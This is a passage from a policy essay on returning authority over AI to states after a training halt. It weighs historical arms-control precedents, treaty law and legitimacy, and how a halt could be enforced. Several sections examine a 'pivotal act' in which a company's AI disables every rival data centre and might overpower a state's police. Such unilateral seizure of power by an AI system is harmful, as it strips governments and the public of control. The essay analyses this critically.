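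The Allies therefore returned authority in stages, with industry first and armed forces three years later. They also kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in West Germany. France and West Germany shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, and a protector, the United States, which probably did as much to prevent an arms race between them as the rules on coal and steel. But the new West German army contributed to the larger arms race between East and West, and the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Warsaw Pact within days of West Germany joining NATO.

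### Argentina and Brazil, from 1991

Argentina and Brazil always controlled their own nuclear programmes, so they are an example of national control without a race rather than of authority being returned. Military governments in both countries refused to join the NPT and built enrichment plants in secret. Argentina revealed its plant in 1983, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it too could enrich uranium. Each had reason to think the other wanted a bomb.

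In 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and gave up nuclear explosions of any kind. They created an agency, ABACC, to inspect each other's plants and keep accounts of all nuclear material in both countries. A separate agreement with the IAEA adds outside inspectors.

Neither country has built a bomb, and both later joined the NPT, but they kept the technology. Brazil still enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, in order to protect its secrets, and the two sides had to compromise.

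The agency was the last step in a reconciliation. The two countries settled a dispute over a dam in 1979, and elected governments replaced the military ones in 1983 and 1985. The two presidents began showing each other their secret plants in 1987. By the time inspectors started work, neither government had much reason to want a bomb. The agency gives each government early warning if that changes. This is useful, but much easier than restraining two states that want to race.

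### What separates the cases

| Case | What remained once states were free to decide | Relations at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | No limit on Japan | Hostile and getting worse | A race, with work starting on the first day |
| Test pause | Talks, but no inspection | A crisis over Berlin | About 50 Soviet tests and an American reply within 15 days |
| New START | No limit and no inspection | Hostile | Stalled talks, and too early to tell |
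| Ruhr | Common rules and Allied troops | Improving, with a shared enemy | More steel, but no race between France and West Germany |
| Argentina and Brazil | Mutual inspection | Friendly | No weapons in 35 years |

The five cases in the table cannot show whether common limits prevent a race. The two cases that kept shared rules had no race, but they were also the only two in which relations were good. The rules may have kept the peace, or friendly governments may have found it easy to agree on rules.

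The naval treaties offer a better comparison, because the same limits ended for every pair of countries on the same day. In 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a race in building cruisers, according to Hall, and the London treaty prevented it. By 1936 both were more worried about other countries than about each other. They regained the freedom to race on 1 January 1937 but did not use it against each other, although both built to match Japan. They did agree with France on new limits on the size of ships, so they were not entirely free of rules. But the new limits did not cap the number of ships, so a race in numbers would have been legal.

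The choice of cases also affects the result. These were chosen because they are well known and their outcomes differ, so the number that led to a race does not show how often ending a limit causes one. Adding North Korea, which left the NPT and then built a bomb, would make the record look worse, while adding the dozens of states that could build nuclear weapons but have not would make it look better.

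None of the five cases closely matches a return of authority over AI. The test pause is closest to a return with the halt in force, because the states maintained a complete stop themselves, with nobody above them. It lasted almost three years without any inspection, then collapsed in a crisis. The Ruhr is closest to a return after a pivotal act, because the Allies had won total control of Germany and gave it back by choice, though they kept their troops there while they did so. Neither case shows what happens when an overwhelmingly powerful enforcer hands its authority to rivals and leaves.

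### Whether the end of a limit causes the race

Japan and the Soviet Union ended arms limits because they already wanted to arm. Rivalry helped cause both the end of each limit and the building or testing that followed, so ending the limits may have mattered less than it seems.

One way to test this is to ask how much the limit had held states back. Some scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even though violators are rarely punished, and concluded that punishment was not very important. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states may keep most treaties because the treaties require little of them. They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a deeper treaty usually gives each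 side more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to survive.

The same reasoning applies to how treaties end. If a treaty only required states to do what they would have done anyway, little will change when it expires, and that calm is no evidence that states can be trusted with the freedom to arm. If the treaty was deep, meaning that it kept states from arming as they otherwise would have, we should expect them to do so once it ends.

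New START had come to require little of Russia in at least one respect. By Russia's own figures, it had 527 deployed missiles and bombers when the limits took full effect in 2018, 173 fewer than the treaty allowed. It was closer to the limit on warheads, with 1,444 out of 1,550. If Russia's deployments stay at their current level over the next few years, that may be due more to its own costs and plans than to restraint.

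The naval treaties limited battleships much more tightly than cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The limits on these smaller ships allowed the United States more than it had, and it began building towards them in 1933, while the treaties were still in force. Japan's building also picked up before the treaties ended. The increase in smaller ships therefore came from rivalry and the depression, not from the treaties' expiry. Apart from two ships that Britain began in 1922 and a few exceptions for France and Italy, no country bound by the treaties could legally start a new battleship before 1937. Britain then started five within seven months. The end of the treaties therefore explains when governments began building battleships, although rivalry was the reason they wanted more warships.

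The loss of the limits also made the rivalry worse. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. The three governments correctly assumed that it was, and within months they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They were reacting to Japan's secrecy as well as to its ships, and under a treaty with inspections they might not have had to guess.

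In the test pause, the two effects fell on different countries. Rivalry led the Soviet Union to resume testing, under pressure from the Berlin crisis and its own generals. The end of the pause then led the United States to resume too. According to another history from ICAAD, the United States had been legally free to test for twenty months and was still studying whether to do so when the Soviet decision settled the question.

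These cases suggest that returning authority to states would not create the motive for an AI race. If Norland and Vesta were rivals throughout the halt, the motive would already exist, and returning authority would remove what had kept them from acting on it. If they had stopped being rivals, they might behave like Britain and the United States in 1937.

A halt on AI would also be very deep, because it would forbid companies to train the systems they most want to build. The gap between what they could do and what they were allowed to do would probably grow every year. The end of a halt should therefore look more like the end of the limits on battleships than the end of New START. Some of the burst of training that followed would be delayed work that each country wanted to do anyway, like Britain's replacement of its old battleships. A rival would find it hard to tell that work from an attempt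 to get ahead.

### Speed and private companies

Warships took so long to build that rivals had time to respond. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, about seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty and four years after work on the hull began. A country could hide a battleship's size for a while, but not the fact that it was building one. Congress could debate its response for more than a year and still order ships that mattered in the war.

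A data centre takes much less time to build than a battleship. Finke cites one for frontier AI that was built in about four months, and a planned gigawatt-scale site that should take twelve. If the chips are already running existing models, a state may not need to build anything. In the example of Norland and Vesta, a prepared country trains a decisive system in 4.4 months. Japan gave two years' notice, which was less time than it took to build a battleship but would be enough to train such a system several times over.

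In this respect AI is more like nuclear testing, where the Soviet Union prepared for months out of public view and then resumed testing within a day of announcing that it would. The United States could respond in two weeks because it could run a small underground test at short notice. A country that needed a year to restart its AI programme could not respond that quickly.

Another difference is the role of companies. Only governments buy battleships, so a naval limit shrinks the industry that makes them. Hall notes that in Britain some shipyards turned to merchant vessels and others closed, until only one supplier of guns and armour remained, which the navy kept in business with the little work there was. This later slowed rearmament. A halt on AI training would not have the same effect if people could keep using existing models. AI companies would still have customers, engineers and chips,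 and would be ready to resume training when the law allowed.

Companies would also have a strong interest in changing the law. Finke expects them to work hard at meeting whatever conditions would loosen a limit, regardless of what those conditions are for. In the two arms races above, most of the pressure to resume came from people inside the state, the Japanese admirals and Soviet generals. After a full return of authority, a company could start a race without any government deciding to have one. If Norland merely failed to pass a law, a company there could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and Vesta would see the run and have to guess whether Norland's government was behind it.

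Companies do not always push for arms, however. After 1918 American shipyards were glad to go back to building merchant ships, which were profitable enough. AI companies that earned well from permitted models might also be patient. But they would have less reason to be content than the shipyards had, because a more capable model, though more dangerous, would also be a better product.

Of the five cases, only the Coal and Steel Community gave an international body direct power over private companies. If a German steelmaker broke the rules, the High Authority could fine it without asking the German government to act, and France did not have to treat the violation as a decision by Germany. An AI agreement with similar powers would give Vesta a way to deal with a reckless company in Norland before it had to decide whether Norland itself was racing.

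## Whether only states can make a limit on AI legitimate

The Coal and Steel Community's High Authority could fine a German steelmaker although no German had voted for its members. Its right to do so came from a treaty that West Germany's parliament had approved. People who want to return authority over AI to states argue that a lasting limit on AI must likewise rest on states, because it needs both legitimacy and force, and only states have both. Legitimacy is harder to define than force, partly because people use the word in two senses.

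### Having the right to rule and being thought to have it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. An inspectorate might have the right to close a data centre in Vesta even though most Vestans regard it as a foreign occupier. People might also accept the rule of a company that had lied to them about the disaster it claimed to prevent.

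A limit's stability depends directly on its legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning whether people accept it as rightful. Japan's government lawfully signed the naval treaties, but many of its officers never accepted the ratio they set, and their opposition helped to end the limits. With AI, the attitudes of individual engineers matter too. Scher expects whistleblowers to be among the best sources on secret projects, and an engineer is more likely to report her employer if she thinks the ban is rightful.

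A government may keep to a limit because it fears punishment, expects to gain, or believes the limit is rightful. Buchanan and Keohane think that belief may be more durable than the other two reasons, because interests change and threats lose their credibility. In Gan's model, growing stocks of compute eventually make an agreement not worth keeping. A government that also thought the limit rightful might keep it for longer, though nobody knows how much longer.

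The right to rule affects stability indirectly. If people accept a halt because they believe a catastrophe was days away, and documents later show that it wasn't, they may stop accepting the halt.

### The case for states

The claim about legitimacy has two premises:

1. A limit is legitimate only if the people it binds have authorised it.
2. People can authorise a limit only through their states.

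*Conclusion:* only states can make a limit on AI legitimate.

Premise 2 has a good deal in its favor. Norland's parliament can turn a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations into law for every company in the country, and its courts can hear a company's complaint that inspectors misapplied it. Treaties rest on the consent of states, and in a democracy voters can remove the government that signed one. Governments also care about this authority. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy as a violation of its sovereignty.

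International bodies seem to be a poor substitute for states. Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He saw them as systems of bargaining between officials, over whom citizens have little control. A Norlander who dislikes the ceiling can vote against the government that agreed to it, but she has no vote on the official who could change it in an emergency under MIRI's draft treaty.

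It isn't clear what a democratic inspectorate would look like. An economist's reply in the same book, *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, points out that member states often differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. If each state had one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu would count for more than 100,000 times as much as a citizen of India. If votes were allocated by population, India and China would together hold over a third of them, and people in China could not choose who cast their country's votes.

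The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a different reason to think that states are special. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that a state owes its citizens a kind of social and economic justice that it doesn't owe foreigners, because it forces citizens to obey its laws and also treats them as joint authors of those laws. In a critique of Nagel, *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, Mráz (2010) explains that on this view duties of equality exist only where there is a coercive authority whose effects we can attribute to the people it coerces.

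Nagel writes about justice rather than AI, but his account shows what would be missing after a pivotal act, because the enforcer would coerce everyone and nobody outside it could claim any part in making its rules. A treaty applies to people through governments that at least claim to act in their name.

However, Nagel's view only partly supports the case for states. He thinks we have some humanitarian duties to all human beings, including protecting their basic rights. A state that risked killing people everywhere would presumably violate these duties, so it could not defend a dangerous training run by saying that foreigners have no claim on it. Nagel also thinks effective but illegitimate global institutions may have to come first, with legitimacy developing later. If he is right, states are the main source of legitimate authority today but need not always be the only one.

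### Whether a state's consent is its people's consent

Premise 2 is least convincing for autocracies. If Vesta is a dictatorship, its signature on a treaty shows only what its rulers want. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot make an international institution legitimate by consenting to it, because it has no legitimacy to transfer. Nagel's account could also have a perverse result for autocracies. Class notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) ask whether a monarchy would owe its subjects less equality than a democracy owes its citizens, since the subjects have less responsibility for the laws.

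Yet a halt cannot last without the consent of Vesta's rulers, because they control Vesta's chips. Anyone designing an agreement would therefore have to win over such governments, even though, in Buchanan and Keohane's view, their consent adds no legitimacy.

A defender of state consent could reply that requiring it protects weak countries, whatever their governments are like, because nobody can impose an institution on them. Buchanan and Keohane think this protection doesn't justify giving every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them.

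For weak democracies, the problem is that their consent may not be free. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which a small trading country can hardly stay out of without serious harm to its economy. Similarly, if Norland and Vesta make nearly all the world's chips and sell them only to members of their agreement on AI, a country that needs chips for its hospitals will probably sign whatever terms those two have written.

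Even if every state signed freely, many of the people who bear the risk would have no say. Under MIRI's draft, the founders who could amend the limits are the United States and China. Together they have about a fifth of the world's population, and only the United States, with about 4%, chooses its government in competitive elections. Better democracy in both countries would not solve this, because elected governments answer to their own voters and tend to neglect everyone else.

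Premise 1 is open to doubt as well. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law can have some legitimacy because of what it achieves, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. He also rejects global democracy for now, because he thinks people in different countries do not yet depend on each other closely enough for justice to require a common legal order that substantially erodes sovereignty. Advanced AI might be an exception, because if one careless project could kill people on every continent, their safety would depend on a government they had no part in choosing.

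### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane want a test that asks for more than the consent of states but less than a world democracy, which they consider impossible for the foreseeable future. Their Complex Standard looks at several features of an institution:

- **Democratic consent.** Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the institution. Without this, there is a strong presumption that it is illegitimate, but a few of them may refuse.
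- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights. Inspectors who helped a government to track its critics would fail this test.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better. A halt that stopped careful developers but not secret military projects would probably fail.
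- **Integrity.** Its conduct matches its stated rules and aims. If Norland and Vesta justified a halt by its safety but quietly exempted their own armies, they would fail.
- **Openness to challenge.** It gives outsiders reliable information and lets them dispute its policies, its goals and the question of whom it answers to.

The more of the tests of moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity an institution passes, and the more fully it passes them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It does not have to pass all three completely.

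Much of an institution's legitimacy depends on openness, because outsiders can rarely see whether it keeps its own rules, but they can see whether it answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer can infer from the refusal alone that something is probably wrong.

An AI inspectorate would find this test unusually hard to meet. If it published a full list of forbidden training methods, for example, a secret project could learn from it which methods work. The inspectorate could still publish its reasons for each threshold, the number of inspections and the violations it found, and let outside scientists with security clearance check the rest. But if the public must take the evidence of danger largely on trust, some people will see the halt as a way for the leading powers to protect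 their lead.

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010) objects to two foundations of the standard: the assumption that international institutions exist to achieve certain goals of common welfare, and the attempt to combine fair procedures and good results in a single test. The first objection has some force for AI. If Norland saw a halt as protection against superintelligence and Vesta saw it as a device for keeping Vesta behind, they would disagree about what counts as a benefit, and the standard could not settle the matter until they agreed on what the halt was for. Buchanan and Keohane expect disagreement about goals, so they require institutions to let people contest those goals. This keeps the dispute going in public but does not give a government the answer it needs to decide whether to comply.

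A powerful enforcer could also exploit an exception in Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They allow that an institution might fail one or two of the tests of moral acceptability, benefit and integrity and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, life without it would be grim enough, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Anyone who had carried out a pivotal act would surely claim to meet the first two conditions, but would find the third harder to claim while keeping all the power. Buchanan and Keohane also wrote their standard for bodies that need the consent of states and do not try to monopolise force, so it offers little support to a company that has neither asked for consent nor left anyone else able to resist.

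### A halt that one actor imposes and states later ratify

Suppose a company in Norland develops AI far beyond anyone else's and uses it to disable every large data centre but its own. It prevents anyone from rebuilding for five years. Then it invites governments to take over the halt, and 150 of them sign a treaty that keeps the limit at 10²⁴ operations.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued against such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that other projects could eventually build an AI that kills everyone, even if the first group's AI is safe, but he denies that the first group should therefore shut the others down. Before that group has its AI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. He says that humanity may need ways to destroy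 hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who learn of it have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. The company has to recruit people willing to attack other organisations, and these recruits may come to distrust each other. If the company gets the power it wants, it will be under pressure to use that power quickly. A promise to return authority to states afterwards would do little to calm rivals, because they would have to trust the company to keep it.

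*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes instead that many companies and states make the world safer in separate steps. One example is a network of devices to disable any equipment that appeared to be running an AI outside human control, with different countries designing and installing different parts. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. It is fair to ask states the same questions, because a limit imposed by 150 governments is still coercive.

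A commenter on Critch's first post thought the real disagreement was about whether anyone could persuade institutions such as the United Nations to act. People who favour pivotal acts mostly believe that nobody can. That belief was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, when AI companies ask for public limits and the American and Chinese governments discuss the subject. However, no government has agreed to a halt so far.

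### What the law of treaties would make of it

Two articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) bear on the example. Article 52, as reproduced by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states, voids a treaty procured "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent.

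How Article 52 applies depends on who the enforcer is and what it threatens:

- **A government that would bomb any state that refused to sign.** This is the clearest case, and the treaty would be void. The rule covers only forbidden force, as Bothe (1967), in *Consequences of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, explains, so force that the UN Security Council had authorised would be different.
- **A government that would hack data centres or cut off trade.** Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. Article 52 does not mention economic pressure. The conference that adopted the convention dealt with military, political and economic coercion in a separate declaration, which United Nations records list beside the treaty.
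- **A company.** The Charter's ban on force is addressed to states, so it is unclear whether Article 52 covers a company acting alone. If the company signed the agreement itself, the convention would not apply at all, because it covers only treaties between states.

It may also be unclear whether force "procured" the treaty, because the company destroyed the data centres to stop AI development, not to make governments sign. Governments could argue that they signed freely if the company has since lost the power to do this again, but that argument is much weaker if it still has that power.

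These questions would matter most when a state wanted to leave. Vesta could sign, comply for ten years and then, once it was ready to train a forbidden system, declare that the treaty had been void from the beginning. There might be nobody with the authority to contradict it. While the International Law Commission was drafting the convention, a speaker complained that there was no impartial machinery for deciding what counted as coercion (*Summary record of the 827th meeting*, 1966). Weaker states would already have a grievance to cite. In another AALCO record, Sierra Leone recalls the one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements that had long bound former colonies.

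The company's halt stopped everyone, but under Article 34 a treaty with 150 members would leave more than forty states legally free to build what they like. Requiring consent therefore makes the limit more legitimate but less complete. The Security Council could close the gap, because UN members have already agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists. But any of its five permanent members could veto a similar order on AI, and the other members of the UN would again have little say.

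### Whether return repairs the defect or hides it

Returning authority cannot make the original attack rightful, but it can change why states have to obey the limit. They now obey because the company would stop them if they didn't, whereas after a genuine return of authority they would obey because they had agreed to.

The International Law Commission considered a similar case in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). A state that had been forced to sign a treaty might, once free, want to keep it. The commission thought the treaty should still count as void, so that the state could decide as the legal equal of the other parties. If it kept the arrangement, it would in effect be making a new treaty. By this reasoning, governments could not repair the company's halt by ratifying it. They would have to be able to reject it and then choose to create their own.

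The Ruhr comes close to this. West Germany helped write new rules that bound France equally, instead of permanently ratifying the Allied controls. Its choice was not entirely free, because Allied troops were still in the country.

If the company kept its weapons, returning authority to states would hide whether they accepted the limit. Every government would know what happened to the last people who built a large data centre, and might sign out of fear. The treaty might then look much stronger than it was, because nobody could tell willing members from frightened ones until the company's power faded, which is when the halt would most need willing members.

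If the company gave up its weapons before there was an agreement, governments might start racing while they negotiated. But keeping the weapons until everyone had signed would taint the agreement, because governments would have signed under threat. The company could reduce this problem by setting a date on which it would destroy the weapons whether or not there was a treaty. Governments could then refuse to sign without being punished, and the halt would hold while they negotiated.

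Many of them would still sign because they feared a race. That is not coercion in the same sense, since the danger would come from the technology and from each other rather than from a threat to make them sign. But if the company kept its own advanced AI, or gave it to Norland, Vesta would have good reason to see the treaty as a way of making Norland's advantage permanent.

### States as necessary and states as sufficient

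The case for states combines the claim that a limit on AI cannot be legitimate without them with the claim that their agreement is enough to make it legitimate. The two claims need different evidence.

The claim that states are necessary, at least for now, is well supported. They have the only institutions through which large numbers of people can approve a limit, challenge it in court or vote out those who accepted it. A halt that most democracies rejected would have a very weak claim to obedience. But this argument does not require every state to agree, or states to run the inspections themselves. They could delegate the work to a joint body, as West Germany and France did with the High Authority.

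The claim that only states can make a limit on AI legitimate supports return with the halt in force and return under common limits, because both give states control of a shared limit. It does not support full return, which would abolish the limit instead of making it legitimate.

A supporter of full return needs something closer to the claim that a state's approval is enough, so that whatever a government decides about AI on its own territory is legitimate because a government decided it. That claim is hard to defend for a technology that could kill people in other countries, though it might be reasonable for one whose effects stayed within one country. Norland's voters can accept a risk for themselves but not for the people of Vesta or Brazil. Full return would therefore give each state authority over its own programme while leaving most of the people in danger with no say over it.

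If states were enough to make a limit legitimate, the other two forms would also be legitimate as soon as governments signed. The problems of autocracy, pressure and excluded outsiders count against that. If Norland and Vesta kept the halt, their consent would give it a much better basis than the company had, but they would still owe other countries a voice in the limits, published reasons for them and a fair way to challenge them. Under common limits they would owe more, because their own programmes would create new risks for people who had never agreed to bear them.

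## Whether only states can enforce a limit on AI

A government's consent can make a limit on AI rightful, but someone still has to shut down the data centre that breaks it. The argument for returning authority depends on the claim that only states have the force to do this. The argument against returning it depends on premise 4, that only force deters states from advancing when others cannot catch a breakout in time.

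If states can force each other to stop, premise 4 is false. If they can force only companies and weaker countries to stop, they could enforce a limit on almost everyone except the powers most likely to break it.

### What enforcement takes

Suppose a company in Norland starts a training run of 10²⁷ operations when the ceiling is 10²⁴. Norland's police can enter the building, its courts can fine the company or jail its managers, and its officials can cut off the power. This authority over people and property, called jurisdiction, would be enough for most violations, because nobody can quickly move a large data centre out of the country. Governments can also control what their companies do abroad. In November 2026 President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres in other countries, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*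 (2026).

If the violator is a foreign company or government, Norland has three other means:

- **Export controls.** Norland forbids its companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license is the H200, Nvidia's second tier, and on 16 November the United States also tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.
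- **Sanctions.** Norland freezes the violator's assets, bans trade with it or cuts its banks off from the financial system. This hurts most when the target depends on that trade, and it usually takes years to work.
- **Force.** Norland sabotages the data centre, blockades the country or bombs it.

Export controls are the most promising of these for AI because so few companies make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. But smugglers can get around the controls. According to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), Jensen Huang, who used to run Nvidia, admitted to the US Senate that some of its chips had reached buyers this way. Controls also give the target country a reason to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind.

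Private companies have some power to enforce a limit on AI. A chip maker can refuse to sell and a cloud provider can close an account, but a competitor may then take the customer unless a government forbids it.

Companies can also promise to police themselves. Under an accord with the White House, six large American companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and stressed self-regulation. An auditor under such an accord can report a dangerous training run but cannot force the company to stop it.

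### How international bodies borrow force from states

The founders of the United Nations tried to give it an army. Under Article 43 of the 1945 Charter, members promise to make armed forces available to the Security Council, on terms to be settled in special agreements. In April 1947, the military chiefs of the five permanent members reported on how this might work. They disagreed about the size of the force, where to base it, and whether each of the five should contribute equally, as the Soviet Union wanted. By the summer of 1948 they were deadlocked, and no state has signed an Article 43 agreement.

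The UN Security Council has asked willing states to fight. It could recommend military help for South Korea in 1950 because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings and so could not cast a veto. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorised members to use force, and a US-led coalition did so. An AI inspectorate would depend on its members in the same way. Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishments for atomic violations would have made it easier to agree on a punishment, but states would still have had to carry it out.

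North Korea's case shows that inspectors can find evidence of a violation and states can still fail to agree on how to respond. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. That year, the inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

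In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site. Its planners feared a war that would devastate South Korea, so the government made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed.

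North Korea left the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council again in February, and the Council discussed it in April without acting. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme, thirteen and a half years after the first referral. North Korea has since tested five more weapons. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

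The effort failed more for lack of will than for lack of means. China and the United States could each have put far more pressure on North Korea, but China feared that its neighbour would collapse and the United States feared a war. The freeze also gained about eight years, although it took a bargain as well as threats. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme by 1998, but the country had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions when they began. Neither North Korea nor Iraq was nearly as strong as Norland or Vesta.

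### When an AI enforces the halt

After a pivotal act, the claim that only states have force is false. If a company's AI can disable any large data centre on earth, the company can maintain a halt without police, an army or nine votes in the Security Council, and it might not have to fear retaliation. The claim becomes true again only when the company gives up the system.

A defender of the claim could reply that the company is itself inside a state, since its staff and servers are in Norland and Norland's police could seize them. But an AI that can stop every other government's programme might also be able to stop Norland's police. If it cannot, Norland can take over the system whenever it likes, so the power to enforce the limit belongs to Norland and every other country is at its mercy.

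The company's force would also be crude. Destroying a data centre is a reasonable response to a secret run of 10²⁷ operations, but far too harsh for a paperwork error. States can escalate from warnings to fines to prosecution, question witnesses, and compensate people they have wrongly punished. A halt that covers research needs these milder measures, because much of the forbidden work could happen on a handful of chips in an ordinary office. Stopping that work would require watching people as closely as a police state does.

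What the company does with its system determines who can enforce the halt afterwards. If it gives the system to Norland alone, Norland will have overwhelming force, and other states' authority will be only nominal. If it gives the system to several governments that must agree before using it, they may disagree, as the Security Council did over North Korea. If it destroys the system, states must rely on their ordinary means of enforcement, and they could not be sure that it had deleted every copy. A government that suspected a copy had survived might observe the halt out of fear, or it might secretly build an AI to defend itself.

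### The best enforcers can also race

The countries best able to enforce a limit are also best able to race. The United States can deny chips to much of the world because American companies design the best ones, and those chips also help keep American AI companies ahead. In October Trump created a unit to coordinate federal work on AI. According to iDNES.cz, its task is to keep America the world leader in the technology.

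An export control can enforce a limit on AI and also help the country imposing it win a race, and the target cannot easily tell which is the aim. In September 2026 Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown and, in the same essay, for continued limits on chip sales to China. China's state-run Global Times dismissed this as a "Cold War playbook", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei may have been sincere about both, but Beijing would find it hard to accept a slowdown that began with China at a disadvantage.

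A few countries have leverage without being serious contenders in the race. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan refused to supply anyone who broke a limit, they could slow even the United States. However, both rely on American protection, and neither could do anything about chips already installed in data centres.

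Norland and Vesta would find it much easier to enforce a limit on other countries. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT while pointing thousands of warheads at each other, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. In the 1970s and 1980s American pressure led South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret nuclear weapons work. Premise 4 is therefore probably false for a country that depends on a great power for chips or protection. It is harder to dismiss for Norland and Vesta themselves, because no one has that kind of power over them.

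### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments that could do most to enforce a limit have agreed to talk. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day but referred to AI rather than superintelligence; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

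Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such measures are voluntary and easy to abandon, but they can prevent misunderstandings, and a rival's departure from an expected pattern may give early warning of trouble. For example, if Norland moved its engineers to one site as a precaution, a working channel would let it explain why before Vesta restarted its own programme.

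Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen in November, when they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November Trump added that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ calls this a new move for him but found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. They could become a limit, but so far they are only an intention. The Straits Times expected the leaders to meet again at a Miami summit in December.

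Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Standard reported. He repeated the line, with his own term for AI, on the day he announced the guardrails, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A Chinese economist whom the newspaper interviewed thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

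China's position is less explicit. When American executives called for a slowdown, its foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urged open development for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The ministry did not quite refuse to slow down, but China's latest five-year plan, quoted in War on the Rocks, sets the goal of seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

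Both governments could do a great deal to enforce a limit, but neither has yet agreed to one. A halt would presumably begin only after their views had changed, so their present views are weak evidence of what they would do ten years into it. They are better evidence that a state able to enforce a limit won't necessarily do so.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

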